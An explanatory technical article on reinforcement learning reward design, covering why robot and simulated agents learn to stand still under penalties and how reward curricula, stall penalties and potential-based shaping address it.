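Ma and colleagues had more success freeing SAC on Continuous Mountain Car. A language model wrote a simple rule for rocking the car, and they added the rule's pushes to the agent's own between steps 50,000 and 53,000. The agent earned high rewards at once and kept rocking the car after the help stopped. An agent given a novelty bonus took 80,000 steps to find a successful route. In further tests, they started the help at points from 5,000 to 40,000 steps, and earlier help worked better. One likely reason SAC recovered when DDPG did not is that SAC's updates use actions sampled from its policy, while DDPG's consider only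 tiny changes to a single action.

A learner that starts with a competent policy can avoid the trap because it already receives the task reward. In the walking example, moving is better than standing from the first update for a robot that starts with a fall rate of 0.2 per cent. Starting the agent in states close to success can have a similar effect. *Where2Start* (2023) reports that ordinary SAC failed to find the best solution on Continuous Mountain Car, while a version that selects its starting states found it.

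Standing still avoids a penalty for action but not a penalty for time. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) finds that exploration is no longer the bottleneck in Mountain Car when each step carries a penalty of 1, even in a deeper valley than usual. If a learner initially values every action at zero, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it has not, so the penalty pushes it to try something else. This does not guarantee success, and *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* describes random exploration as very slow under the same reward when episodes end after 200 steps.

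Learners are more likely to get stuck when the task reward is flat far from success, because partial progress brings no reward to offset the penalties. In the invisible-path gridworld, an extra reward of 0.1 for each step of new progress raised one network design's success rate from 16 to 75 per cent. But frequent rewards do not help if they are unrelated to progress. When Malegaonkar and colleagues instead gave a tiny reward for returning to familiar cells, success fell to between 2 and 7 per cent in the designs with memory, even though the best policy was still to reach the goal.

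### Is the reward or the learning at fault?

When training ends in a stall, a designer can find the cause by comparing a script that does nothing with a policy known to do the task, such as a hand-written controller or a policy trained without the penalty. The designer runs both for many episodes and calculates their average return under the full reward, using the same weights, discount factor and time limit as in training. If the idle script scores higher, the reward itself favours stalling. If it scores lower, the algorithm failed to find a policy that the reward already favours.

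| Example | Idle return | Active return | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, falls on 2% of moving steps | 100 | about 67 | reward, unless a better walker exists |
| Walking robot, falls on 0.2% of moving steps | 100 | about 167 | learning |
| Mountain Car, 100 steps at full throttle, no discounting | 0 | 90 | learning |
| Mountain Car, same trip, γ = 0.99 | 0 | about 31 | learning |
| Gymnasium's humanoid, no discounting | almost 5,000 | over 11,500 | learning |

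The second verdict is more certain, because a single active policy that outscores idling proves that idling is not the best policy. A competent policy that scores lower than idling may simply be wasteful, for example because it was trained without an energy penalty and had no reason to save energy. Before concluding that the reward is at fault, the designer should train that policy further under the full reward and score it again.

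The test could also help explain why Reda and colleagues' two-legged walker balanced without taking a step when the survival bonus was 5. Researchers could take the walkers trained with a bonus of 1 and score them as if the bonus had been 5. If any of them scored higher than the balancing policy, then learning had failed to find a better policy.

Freitag and colleagues made a similar comparison. They trained some agents on the full reward from the start and others on the task reward first, then scored both groups on the full reward. Across twelve tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, the agents trained on the full reward from the start averaged 0.637, and those that started with the task reward averaged 0.690. On four object-handling tasks with a weight of 0.25 on the auxiliary rewards, starting with the task reward raised the score from 0.282 to 0.349 and the success rate from 62.1 to 97.6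 per cent. In these cases, the agents trained on the full reward from the start had missed policies that scored higher on that reward.

In some environments, however, starting with the task lowered the total score. Freitag and colleagues say this happened mostly where the task reward was low and the agent could exploit the auxiliary rewards without learning the task, which suggests that the reward itself was the problem there. When they raised the weight to 0.75 on the object-handling tasks, both groups ended with success rates near zero. The success rates alone are not enough to tell whether the reward now favoured inaction or both groups had failed to find a better policy.

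## How have robots been kept from standing still?

Some engineers whose robots stood still let the robot learn the task before raising the penalties to full strength. This doesn't change the final reward, so it can help only if moving already earns more than standing still under that reward. Others changed the reward so that standing still earned less, which can also work when standing still was the best policy under the original reward.

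### Bringing in the penalties gradually

In 2019, the team training the robot ANYmal found that it stood still when they penalized joint torque and speed. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* attributes this to a local optimum, which may have been easy to reach because the policy chose target positions for the joints. An untrained policy that chooses positions already keeps the robot standing, whereas one that chose torques would have often fallen over. This helped training, but it also meant that the robot started out close to standing still.

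To get the robot walking, the team multiplied the penalties by a curriculum factor k, which started at 0.3 and rose towards 1. After each training iteration, the new factor was the old one raised to the power 0.997. Since k is less than 1, this makes it slightly larger each time. After j iterations,

k = 0.3^(0.997^j)

| Iterations | 0 | 100 | 300 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
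| Factor k | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The team applied the penalty for missing the commanded velocity at full strength from the start. When they trained the robot to get up after a fall, they did this with the penalty for having the body the wrong way up instead.

While the factor k is small, a clumsy robot can still earn more by walking than by standing still. Suppose walking earns 1 more in task reward than standing, and a beginner's walk incurs 2 more in penalties at full strength. Walking is then better only while k is below 0.5. Since k passes 0.5 after about 184 iterations, the robot must start walking more efficiently by then. As k approaches 1 late in training, the extra penalties at full strength must fall below 1 for walking to stay better. If no walk is that efficient, the curriculum only delays the stall.

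The schedule has two numbers to tune, a starting factor and an exponent. The team recommends choosing the starting factor by checking whether the robot tends to stand still in the first hundred iterations, and choosing the exponent so that k reaches about 0.9 or more by the end of training.

Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues (2023), in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the same problem with a small four-legged robot. Their reward had one positive term, for matching a commanded velocity. They subtracted penalties for dragging the feet, slipping, tilting or bouncing, bending the joints far from their starting pose, losing power in the motors and changing the joint targets abruptly. They found that the robot could learn to ignore the command and stand still because this avoided several penalties at once. A robot that stands level in its starting pose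 avoids all of them except the power penalty, which remains because the motors heat up a little as they hold the robot's weight.

Such a robot also collects some of the task reward. The tracking reward is proportional to

e^(−d²)

where d is the difference between the commanded velocity and the actual one. If the command is to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second, a stationary robot gets 78 per cent of the maximum. At 1 metre per second it gets 37 per cent, and at 1.5 metres per second it gets 11 per cent. Averaged over the full range of forward, sideways and turning commands used in training, standing still earns about 32 per cent. Early in training, it earns even more, because Aractingi and colleagues begin with slow commands and gradually widen the range. At half the final range, the average is about 72 per cent.

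Their curriculum factor rises linearly from 0 to 1, so the robot starts with no penalties. They trained three robots with this curriculum and three without it. Those with the curriculum learned faster, varied less from run to run and ended with a higher full reward. Those without it kept their penalties low but followed the commanded velocity poorly. Better policies existed under the same final reward, so the poor result came from the learning process rather than from that reward.

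The reward curriculum may not be the only cause of the improvement. Aractingi and colleagues normally introduced rough ground only near the end of training. When they kept the reward curriculum but used rough ground from the start, the robots also followed the command poorly.

With the curriculum in place, they varied the weight on power loss and tested the robots in simulation at a command of 1.5 metres per second:

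| Weight on power loss | Power (watts) | Velocity error (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.7 | 0.079 |
| 1 | 13.7 | 0.092 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 0.198 |
| 20 | 5.5 | 0.275 |

The robot gradually used less energy and became less accurate, rather than stopping suddenly, as can happen when a weight crosses the break-even point. Aractingi and colleagues consider training to have failed at weights above 10. But even at 20 the robot was still moving, since standing still would have given an error of 1.5.

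The choice of penalty also mattered. With separate penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, the robot used 15.5 watts with an error of 0.122. A single power penalty with a weight of 2 gave almost the same error at 12.0 watts, and it required tuning one weight instead of three.

### Making standing still earn less

*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (Kidziński, Ong and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition and its leading entries. The 425 teams tried to make a simulated human skeleton with a prosthetic leg follow a requested velocity. In the final round, the reward for each step was 10 minus the squared error in velocity, with a very small penalty for muscle effort. An episode lasted 1,000 steps unless the skeleton fell.

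The requested speed was usually around 1.25 metres per second, at which a skeleton that stands still loses 1.56 of the 10 points per step and keeps 8.44. The 10 points per step work like a survival bonus, because a fall ends the episode. Even a skeleton that matched the requested velocity perfectly would have to stay up for 844 steps to earn as much as one that stood still for all 1,000. If its chance of falling were the same on every step, that chance could be no more than about 1 in 2,900 for it to earn as much on average as standing still.

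Mattias Ljungström, whose entry came fourth, found that his agents ended up standing still, and he blamed the low penalty for not moving. He multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12, so the reward for standing still was −2 when the requested speed was 1.25 metres per second. Several other teams also made standing still less rewarding, though not always for that reason. The third-placed team, for example, subtracted 8 from the reward and divided the result by 10 because rewards that were always positive slowed learning.

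The table shows how these changes affect a skeleton that stands still when the requested speed is 1.25 metres per second. It leaves out the effort penalty and any terms the teams added.

| Reward | Standing, per step | Perfect walking, per step | Steps of perfect walking that match 1,000 of standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.44 | 10 | 844 |
| Third place | 0.044 | 0.2 | 219 |
| Fourth place | −2 | 10 | none |
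| Sixth place, first stage | 0 | 1 | none |
| Eighth place | 3.90 | 10 | 390 |

Ljungström's change works best when the requested speed is high. Below about 1.12 metres per second, standing still earns a positive reward again, and at 0.5 metres per second it earns 8 out of 10. The sixth-placed team avoided this by dividing the squared error by the square of the requested speed, so standing still earned 0 whatever speed was requested.

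A negative reward for standing can instead encourage an agent to fall. A fall ends the episode, so a skeleton that cannot walk loses less by falling at once than by standing at −2 per step. Ljungström's agents did learn to walk, and his final entry scored 9,939, compared with about 8,440 for standing still when the target speed is 1.25 metres per second. But the teams changed many things at once, so we can't tell from their scores how much any one change helped.

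The sixth-placed team also trained in two stages. After seven hours with the gentler reward, it switched to one that gave −1 for every step on which the original reward was 9.5 or less. When the requested speed was 1.25 metres per second, a skeleton walking straight ahead had to move faster than about 0.54 metres per second to earn more than one standing still. An untrained skeleton would have received no credit for walking more slowly than that, but this one had already learned the basics in the first stage.

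The starting pose also affected whether agents stood still. The seventh-placed entry began each episode with the skeleton in a pose from a recording of human walking. When its designer, Lance Rane, removed these starting poses, the agents still scored fairly well but learned to favour staying still.

The shape of the task reward can also keep a robot stuck far from the commanded speed. Suppose the command is 3 metres per second and the robot is standing still. Under the exponential reward e^(−d²), speeding up to 0.1 metres per second raises the reward by only 0.0001, so an extra penalty of 0.001 for those first slow steps outweighs the gain. At a command of 1 metre per second, the same small movement would raise the reward by 0.077.

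One remedy is to start with slow commands, as Aractingi and colleagues did. Another is to use a reward function that flattens out less quickly. The eighth-placed team in the prosthetics competition used 10/(1 + d²) because the original reward encouraged standing and barely penalized small errors. At a command of 3 metres per second, speeding up from 0 to 0.1 metres per second raises this function, without the factor of 10, by 0.006, about 60 times as much as it raises the exponential.

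### Paying for the goal only at the end

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, dropped the commanded velocity altogether. They gave ANYmal a target between 1 and 5 metres away and six seconds to reach it. The robot earned the task reward only during the last second, in proportion to

1/(1 + d²)

where d is now the distance to the target. Penalties for torque, joint acceleration, collisions, abrupt actions and hard footfalls applied throughout.

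A robot that has to match a velocity at every step loses task reward whenever it slows down to be careful. Under the new reward, it can slow down, take a detour or choose a gentler gait without losing task reward, as long as it arrives in time. The penalty weights therefore need less tuning. Rudin and colleagues compared the two rewards, using the same penalties and weights, and measured the hardest terrain each robot could cross 95 per cent of the time. The widest gap rose from 0.15 metres with velocity tracking to 1.2 metres with the new reward, and the highest stair rose from 0.22 to 0.4 metres. When they instead gave the distance reward at every step, which encourages the robot to arrive as fast as possible, the widest gap was 0.65 metres and the highest stair was 0.2 metres.

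Giving the task reward late can make the robot stand still. As in Mountain Car, early in training the robot receives penalties for moving long before it receives much reward for arriving. To prevent this, Rudin and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the target and removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum. This temporary reward gets the robot moving but does not affect the final policy's reward.

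The other reason is discounting. The robot's penalties are larger when it walks, and penalties count for less the later they come. The robot therefore learned to stand still until the last moment and then run to the target, which it reached.

Suppose a trip takes n steps with a penalty of c on each, and standing still incurs no penalty. If the robot leaves at once, the discounted penalties add up to

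P = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

Suppose a robot receives a penalty c for each step it moves, and each step of delay discounts rewards and penalties by a factor γ. If leaving at once gives a total discounted penalty of P, waiting k steps first reduces it to γᵏP. Waiting doesn't change the reward for arriving, because that reward comes at the end of the episode either way. With c = 1, γ = 0.99 and a trip of 100 steps, the total penalty is about 63 if the robot leaves at once and about 8.5 if it waits 200 steps first.

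A penalty for standing still can cancel this advantage. If the robot loses s on every step it waits, waiting k steps adds s(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) to its penalties and saves P(1 − γᵏ). Leaving at once is better when

s > c(1 − γⁿ)

which is about 0.63 in this example. The length of the wait cancels out, so the same penalty deters short waits and long ones. And since 1 − γⁿ is always less than 1, a waiting penalty as large as the penalty for moving is always enough.

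Rudin and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the robot moved at less than 0.1 metres per second while it was more than 0.5 metres from the target. The distance condition lets the robot stand still once it has arrived. A robot could avoid this penalty by pacing up and down far from the target. It would still incur the penalties for moving, however, so pacing would earn more reward than standing still only if those penalties were smaller than the one it avoided.

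The late reward also made training less reliable. Rudin and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could make a run fail. They attribute this to the reward being hard to predict, since it comes at the end of the episode and depends on the robot not crashing before then. They reduced the problem by collecting more data for each update and shortening episodes from 20 seconds to 6. Their comparisons support rewarding the goal at the end, but they did not test the waiting penalty separately.

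*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach for a four-legged robot that runs between obstacles at up to 3.1 metres per second. The penalty of 100 for collisions could easily make a robot reluctant to run, so the paper also subtracts 20 for stalling. The robot therefore loses as much reward in five steps of stalling as in one step in collision.

Their stall penalty applies only if the robot is standing still more than 2 metres from its goal and facing more than 105 degrees away from it. Since the robot starts each episode facing a random direction, the penalty would apply in about 42 per cent of starts if the goal is more than 2 metres away. A robot that stands facing its goal avoids the penalty but misses a separate reward of up to 10 per step for running in roughly the right direction. At 3 metres per second, this reward is about 6.7. Within half a metre of the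 goal, the robot gets the full 10 even if it stands still, so it has a reason to arrive early and stay there.

He and colleagues also use two versions of the distance reward, one wide and one narrow. Before weighting, finishing 4 metres from the goal instead of 5 raises the wide reward by 0.062 and the narrow one by only 0.005. The wide reward guides a robot that is still far away, and the narrow one trains it to stop in the right place.

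Some robots have a second policy that takes over when a neural network predicts that the running policy is likely to fail. Because the running policy is not solely responsible for avoiding collisions, there is less need to make it more cautious.

### Comparing training with and without a curriculum

Freitag and colleagues tested a reward curriculum more systematically than the work on ANYmal and Solo12 did. They compared starting with the task to training on the full reward throughout, using the learning algorithms SAC and TD3 (an improved version of DDPG with two critics). The tests covered the twelve control tasks, four object-handling tasks and mobile robot described earlier, with three random seeds for each setting.

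Their curriculum starts with w = 0 and waits until the agent stops improving at the task. To detect this, the program averages the task reward over the last 1,000 steps, smooths the result and fits a straight line to its recent history. The fit gives outliers less influence, so a few lucky episodes do not distort the slope. The program switches to a nonzero w once the slope has stayed below 0.001 for long enough, but only if the average task reward is more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned at the start. This second condition is needed because the slope is also near zero when an agent has not begun to learn.

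The weight then rises linearly to its final value over 200,000 steps. Training lasts two million steps in most of the environments and one million for the mobile robot.

The agent also keeps its experience from the first stage. The program saves the task reward and the auxiliary reward separately for each step, so it can recalculate the total when the weight changes. The agent can then learn from its early attempts how much effort they took, even though effort did not count toward the total reward at the time. This works only for algorithms that can learn from data collected by older policies, such as SAC and TD3.

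The curriculum brought success on the object-handling tasks close to 100 per cent at a weight of 0.25. It also raised the mobile robot's success rate from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent, averaged over weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. On the twelve control tasks, the average task reward rose from 0.419 to 0.594 out of 1.

The success rate and the full reward do not always change in the same direction. The table gives the average full reward for six of the environments, including those with the largest gains and several where the reward fell. The weight is 0.5 for the first three, 0.25 for the two cube tasks and 0.75 for the mobile robot.

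| Environment | TD3 | TD3 with curriculum | SAC | SAC with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Fish Swim | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Finger Turn Easy | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Pull a cube with a tool | −0.02 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Pull a cube | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Mobile robot | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

A few tasks account for most of the improvement. Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger must keep an object spinning, contributes more than half of the total gain in full reward on the twelve control tasks. On the object-handling tasks, the whole gain comes from pulling a cube with a tool, and the average full reward on the other three was the same with and without the curriculum. This fits Freitag and colleagues' view that the method works best when the agent can learn the task but the auxiliary rewards discourage the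 exploration it needs.

In Finger Spin, too, an agent can earn a lot of reward without doing the task. Freitag and colleagues report that agents trained on the full reward did not learn the task at all, yet scored about 0.45, more than half of what the successful agents earned. In Fish Swim, TD3 scored 0.51 when trained on the full reward from the start and only 0.38 with the curriculum, although the three curriculum runs varied widely. If an agent earns less by trying to swim than by keeping still, the problem is in the reward, and a curriculum cannot correct it.

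The mobile robot became over-cautious more mildly. TD3 agents trained on the full reward often earned slightly more reward than those trained with the curriculum because they used smaller actions and took a little longer to finish. The auxiliary rewards can be positive on every step, so a robot that drives smoothly can earn more by arriving later.

In another experiment with this robot, Freitag and colleagues put the bonus for reaching the goal inside the weighted sum. With a final weight of 0.5, the bonus was worth only 5 in the second stage instead of 10. SAC with the curriculum then had trouble learning the task, and they concluded that ignoring the goal and collecting the auxiliary rewards had become the better policy. They had also tried a collision penalty, but dropped it because it mainly hindered exploration and did not improve the final policies.

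The near-zero success rates at a weight of 0.75 on the object-handling tasks may have a similar cause. The curriculum agents at that weight went through the same first stage as the ones that succeeded almost every time at 0.25, so they had probably learned the tasks before the penalties began. If so, they lost the skill afterwards. A final reward that favoured inaction would explain that loss, but unstable learning could also explain it.

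Having a first stage mattered more than the details of the schedule. On five of the tasks, Freitag and colleagues compared several switching rules with fixed switches after 250,000, 500,000 and one million steps. Only the switch at 250,000 steps did noticeably worse, and it still did better than training on the full reward from the start. Raising the weight all at once worked almost as well as raising it gradually. In a test with only two seeds on two tasks, discarding the stored experience made training less stable but led to similar final results.

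This tolerance may help explain why such different schedules worked for ANYmal and Solo12. But it applies to agents that already do the task well when the penalties begin, and an agent penalized too early can still stall. Freitag and colleagues also cite Leyendecker and colleagues (2022), who worked on robotic assembly and raised the weights as the robot became more successful instead of following a fixed timetable.

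Freitag and colleagues also cite one contrary result. Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2025) trained a system to make driving decisions for autonomous trucks and added terms to its reward in three stages. Freitag and colleagues report that the team found this curriculum largely ineffective. Haghir Chehreghani is an author of both papers, but the later one does not explain why the results differ.

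One possible explanation is that the truck learner was never trapped by its penalties. In Freitag and colleagues' own tests, SAC scored 0.92 on catching a ball in a cup both with and without the curriculum, because it could already learn that task under the full reward. Another is that the final reward favoured too little driving, in which case adding its terms in stages would not have helped either. Comparing the scores of a competent driving policy and an idle one under the final reward would help distinguish the two explanations.

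## When does a shaping reward leave the best policy unchanged?

Rudin and colleagues removed their shaping reward for progress once their robot could reach the target. A shaping reward that stays in place can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which ends the episode. To draw the agent towards the goal, the designer adds 0.02 for every step the agent spends on the cell next to the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying on that cell forever is worth 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, while stepping into the goal is worth 1, so the best policy is to walk to that cell and stay there.

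Here the agent stalls although nothing in the reward penalizes the agent. The bonus has a break-even weight of 1 − γ, or 0.01 per step. At a weight of 0.005, waiting is worth 0.5, so the agent finishes the task. But if the designer raised γ to 0.999, the same weight would make waiting worth 5, and the agent would stall again.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, had a similar problem with a simulated bicycle that had to balance and then ride to a goal. They taught the agent to balance by penalizing only falls. Randløv (1998) reports in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article for a Danish physics magazine, that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. A fall penalty can make a walking robot stand still, but this agent could not avoid falling by stopping, because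 it controlled only the handlebars and how far it leaned.

Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for driving the bicycle towards the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. In their account, quoted in Klassen's lecture on the theorem below (*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, 2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap the agent earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. If this reward had been proportional to the distance gained, a lap with a radius of 20 metres would have earned credit for 40 metres of progress, even though the bicycle ended the lap where it began.

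Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The agent can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 point per round trip, which eventually adds up to more than 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, a round trip loses 2 points, just as it did without the shaping reward.

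### Shaping with a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of balance works in general. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chose.

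To see why, add up the shaping rewards for the first three steps, with their discounts:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n steps, what remains is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the boundedness condition explicitly. Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gets the same total from shaping, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same. As Klassen points out, nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. A policy that earned 0.1 less than the best one before shaping still earns 0.1 less.

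The result holds at every weight. Multiplying F by w gives the same shaping reward as multiplying every potential by w, so each policy's return becomes

return = T − w × Φ(s₀)

On a graph of return against weight, these lines all have the same slope. They never cross, so there is no break-even weight.

In the waiting example, let the cell next to the goal have a potential of 2 and every other cell, including the goal, a potential of 0. Each step the agent waits there earns 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02, and stepping into the goal earns 1 − 2 = −1. Waiting forever has a discounted total of −2, so finishing is better by 1, the same margin as without the shaping reward.

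A designer could keep the reward of 0.02 for waiting by using a potential of −2, since 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02. But stepping into the goal would then earn an extra 2. The table compares the returns for an agent that starts on the cell next to the goal.

| Policy | No hint | Bonus of 0.02 | Potential of 2 | Potential of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Wait 100 steps, then finish | 0.37 | 1.63 | −1.63 | 2.37 |
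| Wait forever | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

With a potential, every return moves by the same amount. The plain bonus adds more the longer the agent waits.

The last column also shows that an agent can earn shaping rewards without making progress. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that every step around a cycle can earn a positive shaping reward, but the agent gains nothing by looping because it would have received the same total shaping reward without looping. So when Wiewiora (2003) writes in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that no cycle of states brings a net benefit from shaping, this is true only in comparison with other policies.

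### Rewards that are not potentials

The theorem also has a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. For any shaping reward that does not come from a potential, there is some environment and some task reward for which every policy that is best with the shaping reward is suboptimal without it. A designer therefore needs a potential only to get a guarantee that holds for any task. In a particular task, a shaping reward without one may still leave the best policy unchanged, as the waiting bonus of 0.005 does at γ = 0.99, but the designer then has to check again whenever the discount factor or the task changes.

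Penalties for energy use, falls or side effects generally cannot be potential-based, because designers add them to change the best policy. A potential-based energy penalty would subtract the same total from a robot that walked efficiently as from one that wasted energy on needless movements.

A survival bonus is close to a potential-based shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as giving every state a potential of −c/(1 − γ). For a bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, that potential is −100. But this leaves the best policy unchanged only if the episode never ends or the potential is zero where it ends. If the potential is zero there, a robot that falls moves from a potential of −100 to 0 and receives 100, which is the bonus of 1 for that step plus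 the 99 in future bonuses it lost by falling. Real survival bonuses don't include this final reward, so they act like a penalty for falling.

### Where the episode ends

When an episode stops after n steps, the total shaping reward still contains γⁿΦ(sₙ), which depends on where the agent ended up. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this term can change the best policy. In his example, the agent chooses between two goals. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the agent starts from a state with a potential of 0 and γ is 0.99, it gets about 110 for the first goal and 990 for the second. It prefers the second goal whenever γ is above about 0.1.

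Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. This fails because the states just before the two goals could differ in potential by the same amount. His solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up.

The rule applies whether an episode ends at a goal, in a crash, or at a time limit. If time runs out while the agent is in the middle of a room, that spot has a potential of zero for that episode but keeps its usual potential in others.

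Shaping can reward a robot for falling without encouraging it to fall. Suppose a robot's potential is minus its distance from a target in metres, and it starts 5 metres away. Without discounting, a robot that walks 3 metres and then falls gets 3 for its progress and 2 for the fall, for a total of 5. A robot that falls at once also gets 5. Shaping gives neither an advantage over a robot that reaches the target, which gets the same 5 plus the task reward.

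### Why the weight still affects learning

A perfect optimiser would choose the same policy at any weight, but a real learner may not find it. A result by Wiewiora helps explain why. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, stores a Q-value for each action in each state, which estimates the return from taking that action and then acting well. Wiewiora proved that shaping with a potential has the same effect as adding each state's potential to its starting Q-values and leaving the reward unchanged. Given the same experience, both learners make the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities if those probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as they do in most common methods.

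The potential therefore works as a first guess, which the learner corrects with experience. A good guess can save a lot of time. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose starting values are too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. A bad guess can send the learner the wrong way and, according to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), can slow learning by any amount.

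The weight sets the size of the guess. In this version of the earlier example, the agent next to the goal always picks the action with the higher Q-value. Its Q-values start at 0, each update moves a Q-value a tenth of the way towards its new estimate, and every episode starts on the same cell. With a potential of 2, finishing earns −1 at once, while each step of waiting earns −0.02. Finishing is the better policy, but waiting looks better at first because its small penalties add up slowly. A larger weight on the shaping reward makes waiting look better for longer.

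| Weight | Potential of the cell | Reward for finishing | Steps spent waiting before finishing always looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | at most 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | about 690 |
| 10 | 20 | −19 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | 200 | −199 | about 5,300 |

This agrees with a condition that Müller and Kudenko derive. If reaching the goal earns 1, other steps earn 0, and the Q-values start at 0, all potentials should lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the learner's first visit to the goal can discourage it from going there again.

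They also show that the starting Q-values matter. When the learner first tries an action in unfamiliar territory, the Q-value rises only if the reward, including shaping, is greater than

(1 − γ) × starting Q-value

With γ = 0.95 and Q-values starting at 1, a move must at first earn more than 0.05 to raise its Q-value, so a good move that earned 0.03 would look like a mistake. Even a perfect potential does not prevent this. Müller and Kudenko tested a learner on a 25-by-25 gridworld, using the true value of each cell as that cell's potential. The learner improved quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

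Their remedy is to shift all the potentials by a constant, except where the episode ends. This adds the same amount to the reward for every step except the last. In another gridworld experiment, with a reward of 1 at the goal, they tried three starting values and three shifts. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the best route within 250,000 steps, even though the underlying potential ranked the cells correctly in every case. By their formula, the matching shifts changed the reward by just −0.05, 0 and 0.05 per step.

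When each step gave a reward of -1 instead, the matching shift lowered the potentials by about 20. Because the potential had to return to zero at the end of an episode, the learner got a large reward wherever time ran out. This rule leaves the best policy unchanged, but in this case it also made that policy harder to find. Some runs kept returning to a place where an earlier episode had stopped and never learned to reach the goal, while others learned very quickly.

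Müller and Kudenko then tested shifts with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, where an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, shaping sped up learning when the shift was zero or negative. With any positive shift they tried, the agent scored close to zero. One reason may be that with γ = 0.99, a shift of 1 adds 100 to the reward for dropping the pole. In a version of Mountain Car with a penalty of 1 per step, they used the car's speed as the potential. The agent solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 worked best because it cancelled the penalty.

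A potential that rises smoothly towards the goal has a further drawback. Suppose it goes from 0 to 1 over a route of 1,000 steps, so each step forward adds 0.001. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for that step is

0.99 × (Φ + 0.001) − Φ = 0.00099 − 0.01Φ

which is negative once Φ is above 0.099. After about a tenth of the route, every correct step earns a small penalty. Standing still earns a slightly larger one, so the hint still favours moving, but a learner that starts with Q-values of 0 sees both as disappointing. Müller and Kudenko make the potential grow exponentially instead, so that the smallest improvement with a positive reward is the same everywhere on the route.

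### Getting stuck behind a wall

Using distance to the goal as a hint misleads an agent that has to go around something. Suppose a robot is 2 metres from its goal with a wall in between, and on every step it receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal in metres. The way around takes 20 steps at an average distance of 3 metres. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 200 for staying at the wall forever and about 55 for the detour, so a perfect optimiser takes the detour. But the first steps of the detour increase the distance, and a robot that turns back after a few of them loses more reward than if it had stayed. Staying at the wall is therefore a local optimum.

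Turning the distance into a potential does not remove this trap, because each step away from the goal still earns a negative shaping reward, even though the theorem guarantees that the detour is still the best policy. A better potential would measure the distance along the shortest path around the wall, if the designer knew that path. Klassen describes a gridworld experiment in which Ng and colleagues built a little knowledge of the environment into the potential. The agent moved in the intended direction 80 per cent of the time and in a random direction otherwise, so they divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate how many steps remained.

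*Keeping Your Distance* confirms that simple distance rewards often fail in this way and proposes a remedy that needs no map. The learner makes attempts in pairs, and each attempt earns more reward for ending near the goal and far from its partner's endpoint. If both attempts end at the same wall, neither earns much, so the learner has a reason to try somewhere else. The balance between the two parts of the reward depends on where the attempts end, so the designer does not have to set it in advance.

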